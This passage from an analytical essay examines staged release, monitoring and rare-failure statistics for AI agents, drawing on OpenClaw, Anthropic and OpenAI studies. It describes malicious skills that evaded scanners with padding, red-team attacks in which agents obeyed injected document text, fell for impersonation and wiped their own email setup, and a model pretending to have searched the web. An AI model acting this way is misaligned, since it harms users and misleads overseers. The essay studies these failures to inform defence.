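The maintainers responded by adding two scanners to ClawHub: VirusTotal, an established malware-checking service, and ClawScan. ClawHub then blocked downloads of skills that the scanners flagged as malicious. Unit 42 nonetheless found five malicious skills that people could still download between February and May:

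- One contained 22 megabytes of filler, which made the file too large for many scanners to examine. Another security firm had disclosed it in March, but it was still available in mid-May.
- Two used the same kind of fake setup step as the February campaign, and one of these had passed the automated check.
- One fetched a list of financial products from its publisher's server each time it ran and steered users to links that earned the publisher a commission.
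- One had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate a token's price.

The publisher of the financial skill could change the agent's recommendations at any time without editing the skill users had installed. Neither a review before installation nor a small trial can detect changes made later.

After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help with screening. Five is far fewer than 341, which suggests the scanners helped, but five is only the number Unit 42 found. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, so it benefits when people worry about them.

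### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* is the closest thing OpenClaw had to a careful small trial. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks with six OpenClaw agents, each running on an isolated virtual machine. The agents had lasting memory, email, accounts on the chat service Discord and file storage, and they could run any command. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent had an owner, and the other researchers made ordinary requests or tried to break it.

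The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Some of the agents' failures needed little technical skill to provoke:

- An agent refused to reveal the social security number in an email, but when a researcher asked for the whole email, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details.
- Another agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine.
- A researcher changed his Discord display name to the owner's. The agent saw through this in the original channel by checking the account's ID, but believed it in a new private channel and deleted its own memory and settings files.
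- Two agents told to reply to each other kept going for at least nine days.

One attack shows how the affordances interacted. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document. He later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in special ways. When reminded of one, Ash tried to talk other agents into shutting down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when told to enforce it. Ash also passed the link to another agent without being asked. Memory preserved the link between sessions, web access let Ash read the new text, and its Discord permissions let it act on that text.

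A missing tool can also be dangerous. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting messages, but it could run commands, so it wiped its own email setup. The researcher had approved this, but the owner had not. The owner's agent lost its email access, and the secret remained on the mail provider's server.

The agents also resisted several attacks. One decoded a hidden instruction to spread false information to other agents and refused to pass it on. It also rejected more than 14 variations of a trick that used fake administrator tags. Shapira and colleagues set out only to show that failures could happen, so their cases don't yield a failure rate.

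The most encouraging result for staged release is how much 20 people found in two weeks. They were trying to break the agents, which ordinary testers rarely do, and they could inspect the agents' internals afterwards. But several had tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one found the gap between channels. After a shorter or less determined trial, the agents might have appeared able to withstand that attack.

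### The study came after the rush

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Steinberger publishes the software |
| 27–29 January 2026 | Attackers upload at least 14 malicious skills |
| 28 January | Moltbook opens |
| 1 February | Ash is already active in the researchers' laboratory |
| 10 February | The researchers upgrade OpenClaw during the study |
| 23 February | *Agents of Chaos* appears |
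| 2 March | OpenClaw has 247,000 stars |

The activity log in Bau Lab's *Memory Dashboard* dates Ash's work to 1 February, four days after Moltbook opened. The study therefore took place during mass adoption, and Shapira and colleagues published it when adoption was well under way. They write that such testing is meant to find weaknesses before large-scale deployment, but they say in their introduction that these agents were already widely deployed.

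The software was public for two months before the rush, so a similar team could have studied it in December and might have found some of the same faults. But nobody had the authority to make the public wait for the results. The software also kept changing, and the researchers switched to a new version before they finished testing the old one.

### How fast the public tools multiply

OpenClaw was unusually popular, so it might be an exception. The growth of MCP tools gives a broader measure of how quickly outsiders can create new combinations. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found that the number of tools on public MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, rose from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026. The number doubled about every two and a half months. The number of possible pairs of tools rose from about 12 million to nearly 16 billion, though hardly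 anyone will ever use most of them.

Stein divides tools into those that read, those that analyse, and "action tools", which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026. Only 36 percent of the published tools were action tools, so users seem to favour them. The number of servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

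One of Stein's examples directly compares outsiders with model providers. An unofficial connector for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added its own to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. People willing to install the unofficial connector could have been giving agents access to their calendars for months before either company released its own, however carefully the companies introduced theirs.

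These figures measure what is available better than what is used. Downloads count installations, not use, and Stein had download data for only about a fifth of the servers. The data may mostly show what developers are trying out. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that more than half of the MCP projects listed in public collections were invalid or of little value. Stein removed many such entries, cutting 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, so most of the growth is probably real. Growth may have slowed since then. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram and Dalle Lucca Tosi, 2026) examined 33,319 GitHub repositories and found that growth peaked in March 2026.

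A provider can't release billions of pairs of tools one at a time, so it would need general rules. For example, Anthropic could have required fresh approval for commands in its desktop app.

### Agents that build and import their own tools

OpenClaw agents can also change their own configurations by editing their instructions, installing software and signing up for services. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set his agent to explore its abilities and connect to platforms for agents. He later found that it had created a profile for him on an experimental dating site and was screening potential matches.

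Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested two ways an agent can extend itself. In the first experiment, an agent could write a small tool for one job and reuse it for another. For example, it might write a tool that unpacks one archive without harm, then be asked to unpack a second. The second archive may contain a file path designed to reach a protected system file, so reusing the tool can do damage. Across 25 such cases and eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 percent of the time on average. In some cases the tool was flawed, and in others the agent left out a necessary check.

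In the second experiment, Shao and colleagues inserted malicious code into eight popular GitHub projects to produce 371 samples, then asked six models to turn them into tools. The best model refused 7.28 percent of the time and the worst two only 0.27 percent. When the instructions told the agent to judge the project's safety first, refusals rose to 69.0 percent for the best model, Qwen3-235B, and from 2.70 to 68.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This short instruction made far more difference than the choice of model, but even the best model still did not refuse nearly a third of the malicious projects.

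These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be more careful. Another language model judged the results of the first experiment, so those figures are less certain than they look.

If agents extend themselves in this way, a staged rollout tests only the configuration they start with. After a month of use, two copies of the same agent may have different tools, and the wider public's agents will have tools that no tester's agent had. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool before the agent keeps it and checking it again when the agent reuses it for another purpose. They didn't test this remedy, but it places the checks at the right time, when the configuration changes.

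In early 2026, OpenClaw agents were not very good at extending themselves. Those in *Agents of Chaos* sometimes installed packages or wrote small programs but often got stuck and needed a person to help. However, AI systems are already speeding up the work of human developers. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 percent of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62 percent in February 2026.

### Early adopters as an informal first stage

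Open software arguably has stages even when nobody plans them, because the first people to try it are a few skilled enthusiasts who know the risks. This may have been roughly true of OpenClaw until January, when a maintainer known as Shadow warned that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. The warning suggests that such people were already arriving. In mid-February, shares in the maker of Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, rose 30 percent in two days. A newspaper quoted by Willison (2026) attributed the rise to excitement about running OpenClaw on the device.

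Skill also protects people less than one might expect. *Agents of Chaos* reports that setup was messy and prone to failure, and that the researchers often turned to a separate coding agent for help. An agent can also lose a user's instructions during compaction, when it condenses a long session to save space. Willison quotes Summer Yue, whose agent lost her original instruction this way.

The second reply is that incidents among early users warn everyone else, and OpenClaw's record partly supports it. Koi found the large campaign within days of the first known malicious uploads, and its findings helped prompt ClawHub to start scanning skills. Because the software and the collection were public, outside researchers could inspect both without asking permission, which is harder with a company's private beta. But the warnings came while many people were already starting to use OpenClaw. Even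 after them, OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, made installation easier but still left the sandbox for untrusted code off by default.

Model providers could also restrict access, since most users depend on a model that runs on someone else's servers. *Agents of Chaos* gives an incidental example of how this could work. An agent using Kimi K2.5 repeatedly stopped with an "unknown error" when a researcher raised politically sensitive subjects, including the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Shapira and colleagues attribute the errors to the service run by Moonshot, the model's provider. If they are right, a provider can interrupt particular requests from an agent it didn't build, and could do the same for a dangerous combination if it could recognise one from the requests it receives. However, a blocked user can switch providers, or download an open-weight model such as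 Kimi K2.5 and run it on their own hardware, where no provider can intervene.

Model providers knew about OpenClaw early. Anthropic had complained about its name by 27 January, and Steinberger announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI and leaving the project to a new foundation. Neither the complaint nor the move limited which affordances people could combine.

The optimist's case is strongest for large organisations, which tend to adopt late and run their own pilots. In March 2026, the Chinese government moved to restrict OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, and by May the company was testing a product based on it internally. Stein also cites a survey in which 68 percent of those deploying agents kept them under tight limits, typically allowing at most ten steps before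 a person had to intervene.

This caution reduces the number of people exposed at work and gives institutions time to learn from others' mistakes. It does much less for freelancers and small businesses, which were already using OpenClaw to find customers, or for people who run it at home. A bank can forbid the agent on its office computers, but an employee can still install it on a personal laptop that holds years of private email.

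## What usage monitoring shows about the configurations people build

Even an OpenClaw agent on a personal laptop usually relies on a provider's servers, so the provider of a popular model handles traffic from a huge variety of configurations, including many it has never tried. If the provider could recognise a harmful combination in that traffic, monitoring might partly make up for the lack of a staged release. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model could review whole sessions because the company's own staff were using the model, but agents that customers build are harder to observe.

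### From conversations to groups

Anthropic developed a method for studying use in bulk without having its staff read through millions of conversations. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024), it works in five steps:

1. For each conversation, a model writes a short summary of, for example, the task the user asked for. It leaves out private details. The software also records simple facts such as the number of turns.
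2. The software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together.
3. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model gives each remaining group a title and a description, and a further check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.
5. The software arranges the groups under broader headings, and analysts browse the groups instead of individual conversations.

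If several hundred people asked the travel assistant to rebook cancelled flights, an analyst might see a group titled "Rebook cancelled flights" and how fast it was growing, but no traveller's name. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which questions how well the method protects privacy, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size.

Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94 percent in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

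Groups of conversations can also reveal harm that no single conversation shows. Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

When Anthropic first let Claude operate a computer, in October 2024, it ran Clio on a large sample of the resulting conversations to look for unforeseen problems. Someone who expects staged release to reveal dangers early would want a provider to do something like this after adding a new capability. Tamkin and colleagues report that the results helped Anthropic refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. They don't describe any specific danger the monitoring uncovered, so it's hard to say how well it worked.

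For safety investigations, Anthropic drops Clio's minimum group sizes and lets a few authorised employees trace results back to accounts. Clio still depends on patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when that behaviour is serious.

What the summaries describe also matters. If the travel assistant leaks a bank message while asking a hotel about rooms, a summary of the user's request will read "hotel enquiry", and the session will be grouped with thousands of harmless ones. A summary of anything the agent did that the user hadn't requested would be more likely to reveal the leak. An analyst can look for surprises within the groups, but the summaries cover only what someone chose in advance.

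### How people supervise their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used privacy-preserving analysis to study agents in Claude Code and in a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which outside developers use to build on Claude. A tool call is a single request by the model to use a tool, for instance to run a command or send an email.

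In Claude Code, half of all stretches of uninterrupted work lasted less than about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes, though it later fell slightly. The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, so the company suspected that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it.

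People also changed how they supervised the agent. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, so the figures don't show that experienced users would catch a dangerous action.

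Permissions are part of a configuration, so a user who stops approving each action has changed their configuration. The first stage of Anthropic's browser pilot lasted three weeks. A tester who runs one session a day has only 21 sessions in that time, so a trial that short mostly tests the cautious habits of beginners. The February figures are from before Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code, so the share of sessions without manual approval is probably higher now.

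In the API sample, about 80 percent of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in 73 percent of calls, and only 0.8 percent of actions seemed irreversible. But human involvement was lower on complex tasks, at 67 percent of calls, compared with 87 percent on the simplest ones.

Claude made all these classifications, and it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The company also often couldn't tell whether an action was real. One of the riskiest groups consisted of agents hiding code to steal access keys, and Anthropic believes that many such cases were security tests.

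The 0.8 percent is a share of actions, not of sessions. If an agent took 100 actions in each session and each action had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, 55 percent of sessions would include at least one irreversible action. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower that share. Even so, the share of long sessions that include an irreversible action could be far higher than 0.8 percent.

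### Separate actions and whole configurations

Anthropic runs Claude Code, so it could follow whole sessions there. It could not reliably tell which requests from outside developers' agents belonged to the same session, so the study analysed each of those agents' tool calls separately.

A separate tool call can still reveal a good deal, because it comes with the agent's standing instructions and the conversation so far. If the travel assistant opens a hotel page and then searches the mailbox in the same conversation, the search arrives with the hotel page in its history, so a monitor could notice that an instruction on the page had led to the search.

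Much of a configuration may lie outside that history. A developer might have one agent read web pages and another handle email, or the assistant might save a note on Monday and act on it on Thursday. The provider receives all the requests but can't reliably connect them. It also can't see what happens in the developer's own software. For example, a person may review every email before it goes out, which makes the agent safer than it looks to the provider.

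To find an interaction effect, a provider would need to compare how often agents with both browsing and mailbox access leak data with how often agents with only one of the two do. That requires counting sessions and knowing which tools and permissions each one had and how it ended. From a sample of separate tool calls, the provider could notice more suspicious emails this month than last, but it couldn't tell which combination was responsible or whether the emails came from 1,000 sessions or a million.

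Rare combinations are especially hard to see. The study left out groups with too few tool calls or too few customers, so a task that only a handful of customers perform doesn't appear in it. Many pairs of Claude's desktop extensions are probably missing for this reason, as will be most new combinations of public tools. A safety investigation without minimum group sizes could include them, but only if someone had a reason to look for them.

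The best data on whole sessions also come from an unusual group of users. A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people up to April 2026, but again only in Claude Code. Nearly half the API tool calls in the February study were also for software engineering. Programmers can usually test an agent's work before relying on it, but someone who lets an agent answer their private email often learns of a mistake from the recipient. Anthropic called for research across the industry on how to link requests into sessions while protecting privacy.

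### When the customer keeps the records

Linking requests requires storing them, which many businesses don't want the provider to do. Banks, law firms and hospitals often used Claude under zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic deleted requests and answers instead of storing them. In June 2026 Anthropic ended this for its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, and began requiring 30 days of storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only when its safeguards can examine many requests together.

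The company later documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords or keys from one session to the next, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

Customers objected to the rule. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had expected it to "pose real risks to our business success". On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of Anthropic's most capable models, with zero data retention. For up to 12 weeks, some businesses were therefore using these models without the monitoring across requests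 that Anthropic had called necessary.

Anthropic released the system itself in stages. The investment firm Bridgewater and the software companies Salesforce and Stripe tested it privately, and a public beta opened to eligible customers on 23 November. Customers now store the records in their own cloud accounts. Software scans the records for patterns across requests, including deliberate misuse and agents that go beyond what their users intended. When it finds such a pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case.

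| | What the customer has | What Anthropic has |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | 30 days of encrypted records in its own cloud account | No copy after the transfer, and no access for its staff |
| A Safety Case | The type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts | An alert and data about the case, but not the conversations |
| Follow-up | Seven days for its security team to review the transcripts and respond | The customer's response |

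*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) gives the deadline and the contents of a Safety Case. It isn't entirely clear how the customer's team reads the flagged transcripts. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), a Brazilian report on the system's documentation, says the safety records are in a protected format that even the customer's staff can't read directly. Presumably the staff use the identifiers to find the conversations in the company's other logs.

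This is better than screening one request at a time, and the customer is in some ways the right reviewer. A bank knows which tools it gave an agent and whether the agent was supposed to email a client, while Anthropic would have to guess. But a bank sees only its own cases. One strange email at each of 20 banks may look like 20 unrelated mistakes, and only Anthropic or a cloud company could notice that they have something in common. If Anthropic receives little more than the type of harm and the status of each case, it could count similar cases, but it couldn't work out which combination of affordances had caused them unless customers chose to report more.

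Learning from real use also becomes harder. Anthropic can use attacks on users of the browser extension in training, but it has promised not to train models or classifiers on data in the new system. A bank may therefore learn something from an attack on it without that directly improving anyone else's protection.

Abdullahi lists several things the system doesn't cover, including the containers in which Claude runs code, uploaded files, and sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for its customers. Anthropic's real-time safeguards still apply. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring, so knowledge of a single incident may be divided among three organisations.

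Monitoring also requires people to read the alerts, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that customers now have to staff that work themselves. It adds that the design advice came from a self-selected group of large buyers. A large bank has a security team that can respond within a week, but a business with 20 employees may not have a security team.

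OpenAI faces the same conflict between monitoring and confidentiality. According to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), OpenAI announced a system in August that monitors safety without keeping customers' requests and answers. Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing a method that would hide requests from the company even while its models process them. Providers may therefore come to see less of their business customers' agents as those agents gain more affordances.

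### Businesses that stage their own agents

A business that builds an agent can avoid some of these problems. It chooses the model, writes the instructions and connects the tools, so it can release that exact configuration in stages. For example, an insurer could let 50 of its 2,000 claims handlers use an agent that reads claims and sends emails, while the agent for everyone else can only read. If complaints or misdirected emails rose among the 50, the insurer could compare them directly with the other handlers and withdraw the agent's ability to send.

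Software companies have begun to sell tools for releasing agents in stages and monitoring them. Help Net Security's *LaunchDarkly adds real-time controls for AI agents in production* describes AgentControl, which LaunchDarkly introduced in May 2026. AgentControl lets a business roll out a changed agent in a controlled way, monitor it and switch to another model if something goes wrong. LaunchDarkly says a change takes effect in under 200 milliseconds. These are the vendor's claims, and they don't show that such rollouts uncover dangerous combinations. A fast switch also helps only after someone has noticed a problem.

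A business may not know about all the agents its staff use, either. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, warns other security chiefs that an employee has probably already connected an agent to something without telling them. Clinton adds that refusing requests leads to "shadow adoption", which produces no monitoring data. The insurer could release its official agent in stages while a claims handler outside the trial, who wants the same help, connects a personal one to the office mailbox.

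## How rare interactions escape small trials

Suppose the insurer's 50 claims handlers use their new agent on 3,000 claims and nothing goes wrong. The agent may still leak customers' files, and the insurer can calculate how common leaks could be without one appearing in the trial. The same calculation shows how a dangerous interaction can go undetected in a small trial and then harm people every day after general release.

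### What a trial without incidents can rule out

If a harm occurs in a fraction p of sessions, the probability that it doesn't occur is 1 − p for one session and (1 − p)ⁿ for n independent sessions. The upper bound on p is the value at which the probability of n sessions without harm is 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

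By the rule of three, after n independent sessions without the harm, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. The insurer can be fairly confident that its agent leaks a file in fewer than one claim in 1,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to calculate this bound instead of assuming that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

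A research preview with 1,000 testers who run 20 sessions each produces 20,000 sessions. If a harm never appears, the upper bound on its rate is 3/20,000, or 1 in 6,667. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 sessions is well below that bound and has only an 18 percent chance of appearing in the trial (1 − e^−0.2). At 10 million sessions a day, it would occur about 100 times a day.

| Rate of the harm | Chance of appearing in 20,000 sessions | Sessions needed for a 95% chance | Cases at 10 million sessions a day |
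|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | 3,000 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% | 30,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 300,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 2% | 3 million | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002% | 3 billion | 1 every 100 days |

Real sessions are not fully independent. If a leak can happen only to people who forward their work email to a private mailbox, a tester who doesn't do this will never see it, however many sessions they run. The trial then works more like a sample of 1,000 people, and it can show only that at most about 0.3 percent of people have the vulnerable setup.

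### Few sessions for each combination

The figure of 20,000 sessions also overstates the relevant exposure if the danger lies in a particular pair of affordances. If only 1 percent of trial sessions use both browsing and mailbox access, exposure to that pair is 200 sessions and the bound is 1.5 percent. A harm that occurs once in every 1,000 sessions with the pair would again have an 18 percent chance of appearing. If three affordances each appear independently in a tenth of sessions, all three appear together in only about 20 sessions, and the bound rises to roughly 14 percent.

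Drug companies face the same problem with small groups of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age. A drug trial with thousands of participants may include very few people over 80, so its bound for them is weak.

The bound does not estimate the actual rate, and the provider may know things that the trial does not measure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) recommends using all the available information when a trial has recorded no events. Suppose a provider has seen similar agents leak files and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that this pair leaks at a rate of once in 1,000 sessions and a 50 percent chance that it never leaks. After 200 sessions without a leak, the provider should still think there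 is a 45 percent chance that the pair leaks at that rate.

A provider could catch more of these harms by giving the same testers tasks that require both browsing and mailbox access. All 20,000 sessions would then use the pair, and the provider could expect about 20 cases of a harm that occurs once in 1,000 such sessions. But it has to choose the pair in advance. Ten affordances make 45 pairs, so testing each pair in 3,000 sessions would take 135,000 sessions if every session used only one pair.

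### Kinds of failure nobody has seen yet

The rule of three applies to a harm that somebody has already defined. A provider may also want to know how often an agent will fail in ways that a trial missed. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 gives a rough estimate. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 20,000 sessions, the chance that the next session contains a new kind is about 12 in 20,000. At 10 million sessions a day, about 6,000 sessions a day would contain a kind of failure that the trial had not found.

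*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to developers who check the results repeatedly and stop testing once the results look good. Stopping at a lucky moment would make an ordinary bound too optimistic, so the paper derives one that stays valid whenever the developer stops.

The reasoning uses an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below, say, one in 1,000. In a simplified version, each session without a new failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.001, and a new failure wipes out nearly all of it. If the true chance were one in 1,000 or higher, the bets would not make money on average, and the gambler would have at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying the money by 20. With no new failures, reaching that multiple takes about 3,000 sessions, the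 same number the rule of three gives.

On real sessions with coding agents, this method gave tighter bounds than simpler methods based on Good's estimate. It requires that the test sessions resemble later use or differ from it in a known way. Someone must also recognise each failure, which OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o did not ensure. Li and colleagues show how a cheap automated judge can help recognise failures if people check enough of its decisions.

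### Harms that grow with the number of users

These calculations assume that a harm is as frequent after release as in the trial. The rate of some harms depends on how many people use the product, so the formula doesn't apply to them, however many sessions the trial includes.

Attackers are the clearest example, as with the malicious skills that appeared once OpenClaw became popular. If attackers had planted malicious hidden text on one in a million of the pages that agents read, a trial of 20,000 sessions with ten pages each would have an 18 percent chance of including such a page. If popularity raised the share to one in 1,000, agents running 10 million such sessions a day would read 100,000 of these pages daily.

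Agents can also affect one another. If one person in 1,000 uses an agent to answer email, about one in 1,000 of the messages those agents send will reach another agent. If the share of people using agents rises to one in ten, so will the share of messages that reach another agent. The number of users would grow a hundredfold, but exchanges between agents would become 10,000 times as common. In these exchanges, agents might spread a malicious instruction or join in an attack, as about 700 did at OpenAI, and a small trial would contain almost no examples.

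A provider can test for these harms if it creates the conditions itself, by hiring people to attack the agent or by running many copies together. It can then learn what might go wrong at scale before it has millions of users. The test won't show how many people will eventually attack the agent, or how hard they will try.

### Most software faults need only a few conditions

Older software research gives optimists some support. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined how many conditions must hold at once to trigger a fault. In an example from NASA (2012), a device failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute, so that fault needed two conditions.

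Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 percent of the flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of the documented failures. No failure in any of these collections took more than six conditions to trigger.

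If dangerous combinations involve only two affordances, a provider with ten affordances to switch on or off doesn't have to test all 1,024 configurations. Six well-chosen configurations cover every pair with both on, both off, and each on without the other. One of the six has everything off, and the other five each have six affordances on. A single test with everything on is much worse, because one affordance could hide the effect of another and no other test would reveal it.

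The evidence has gaps even for ordinary software. Pairwise testing found only about half of the engine and interface bugs in the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Another 233 medical device recalls lacked the detail needed to count the conditions behind each failure, and complicated faults, which are hard to diagnose, may be overrepresented among them. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a summary by the American standards agency NIST, calls the data "certainly not conclusive". But NIST's *Our Research Program* reports the same limit of six conditions in thousands of later failure reports.

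The small number of conditions probably carries over to agents fairly well. The theft through a hotel page needs five conditions, three of which are affordances: browsing, mailbox access and a way to send data out. The other two are a hostile page and the absence of any check that stops the agent.

The testing method carries over to agents less well. Kuhn and colleagues warn that it may not suit software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, and it works best when each setting has only a few possible values. An agent's behaviour depends on the order in which it reads and acts, and the web pages it reads can contain any text. An agent may also fail in the same situation only once in 1,000 attempts on average. A tester would then need about 3,000 runs of each configuration, instead of one, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that failure. The tester also needs a full list of the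 switches, which Anthropic lacked for Cowork.

A fault that takes only a few conditions to trigger can still be rare in use. Regulators learned of the medical device faults only after the devices were on sale, although testing pairs of conditions could have caught nearly all of them. This favours deliberately testing combinations over waiting for users to run into them.

### Forecasting from near misses

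Testers learn more from a trial if they measure how close the agent came to causing harm, as well as whether it did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to predict failures at volumes much larger than those tested.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful answer for every query in a test set, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer. They then fit a line to the ten riskiest queries to show how the worst risk grows with the number of queries, and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

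Suppose the riskiest of 100 hotel pages makes an agent leak data once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 pages does so once in 1,000. As powers of ten, these rates are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size. The method assumes it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of pages. The riskiest of 10,000 pages would then cause a leak about once in 178 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 49. The provider could forecast a serious problem without having seen a leak in an ordinary trial.

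Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the misuse settings they tried, 72 percent were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the others were far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

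The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Extending them to billions of queries is plausible but untested. The researchers also assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries, and they did not study attackers who adapt or users who find new uses for a model. The method therefore handles small samples better than unfamiliar combinations. A provider could apply it to browsing combined with mailbox access, but would need test sessions with that pair and a definition of the harm.

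### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In Deployment Simulation, OpenAI tests a candidate model on past conversations by removing the last reply from each and having the model write its own. Other models then check these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and search for new ones. After release, OpenAI takes the same measurements on real conversations with the model and compares them with the simulation's forecast.

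The main evidence comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, simulation correctly predicted the direction 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and OpenAI reports that predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

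The results were weaker when compared with simply assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, simulation beat that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories and was not more accurate overall.

GPT-5.1, an earlier release, sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues also found that simulation would have revealed this new fault before launch. This is encouraging, because the fault involved a tool and nobody had been looking for it. But the same behaviour produced the largest forecast error for GPT-5.4, with 1.7 cases predicted per 100,000 replies and 35.2 observed, about 21 times as many.

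Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on the outside world. An unreleased model that replays an old task with real tools might delete real files. OpenAI has another model make up the tool's responses instead, using the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past tool responses. In a test on coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a model shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra material, the rate was only 11.6 percent.

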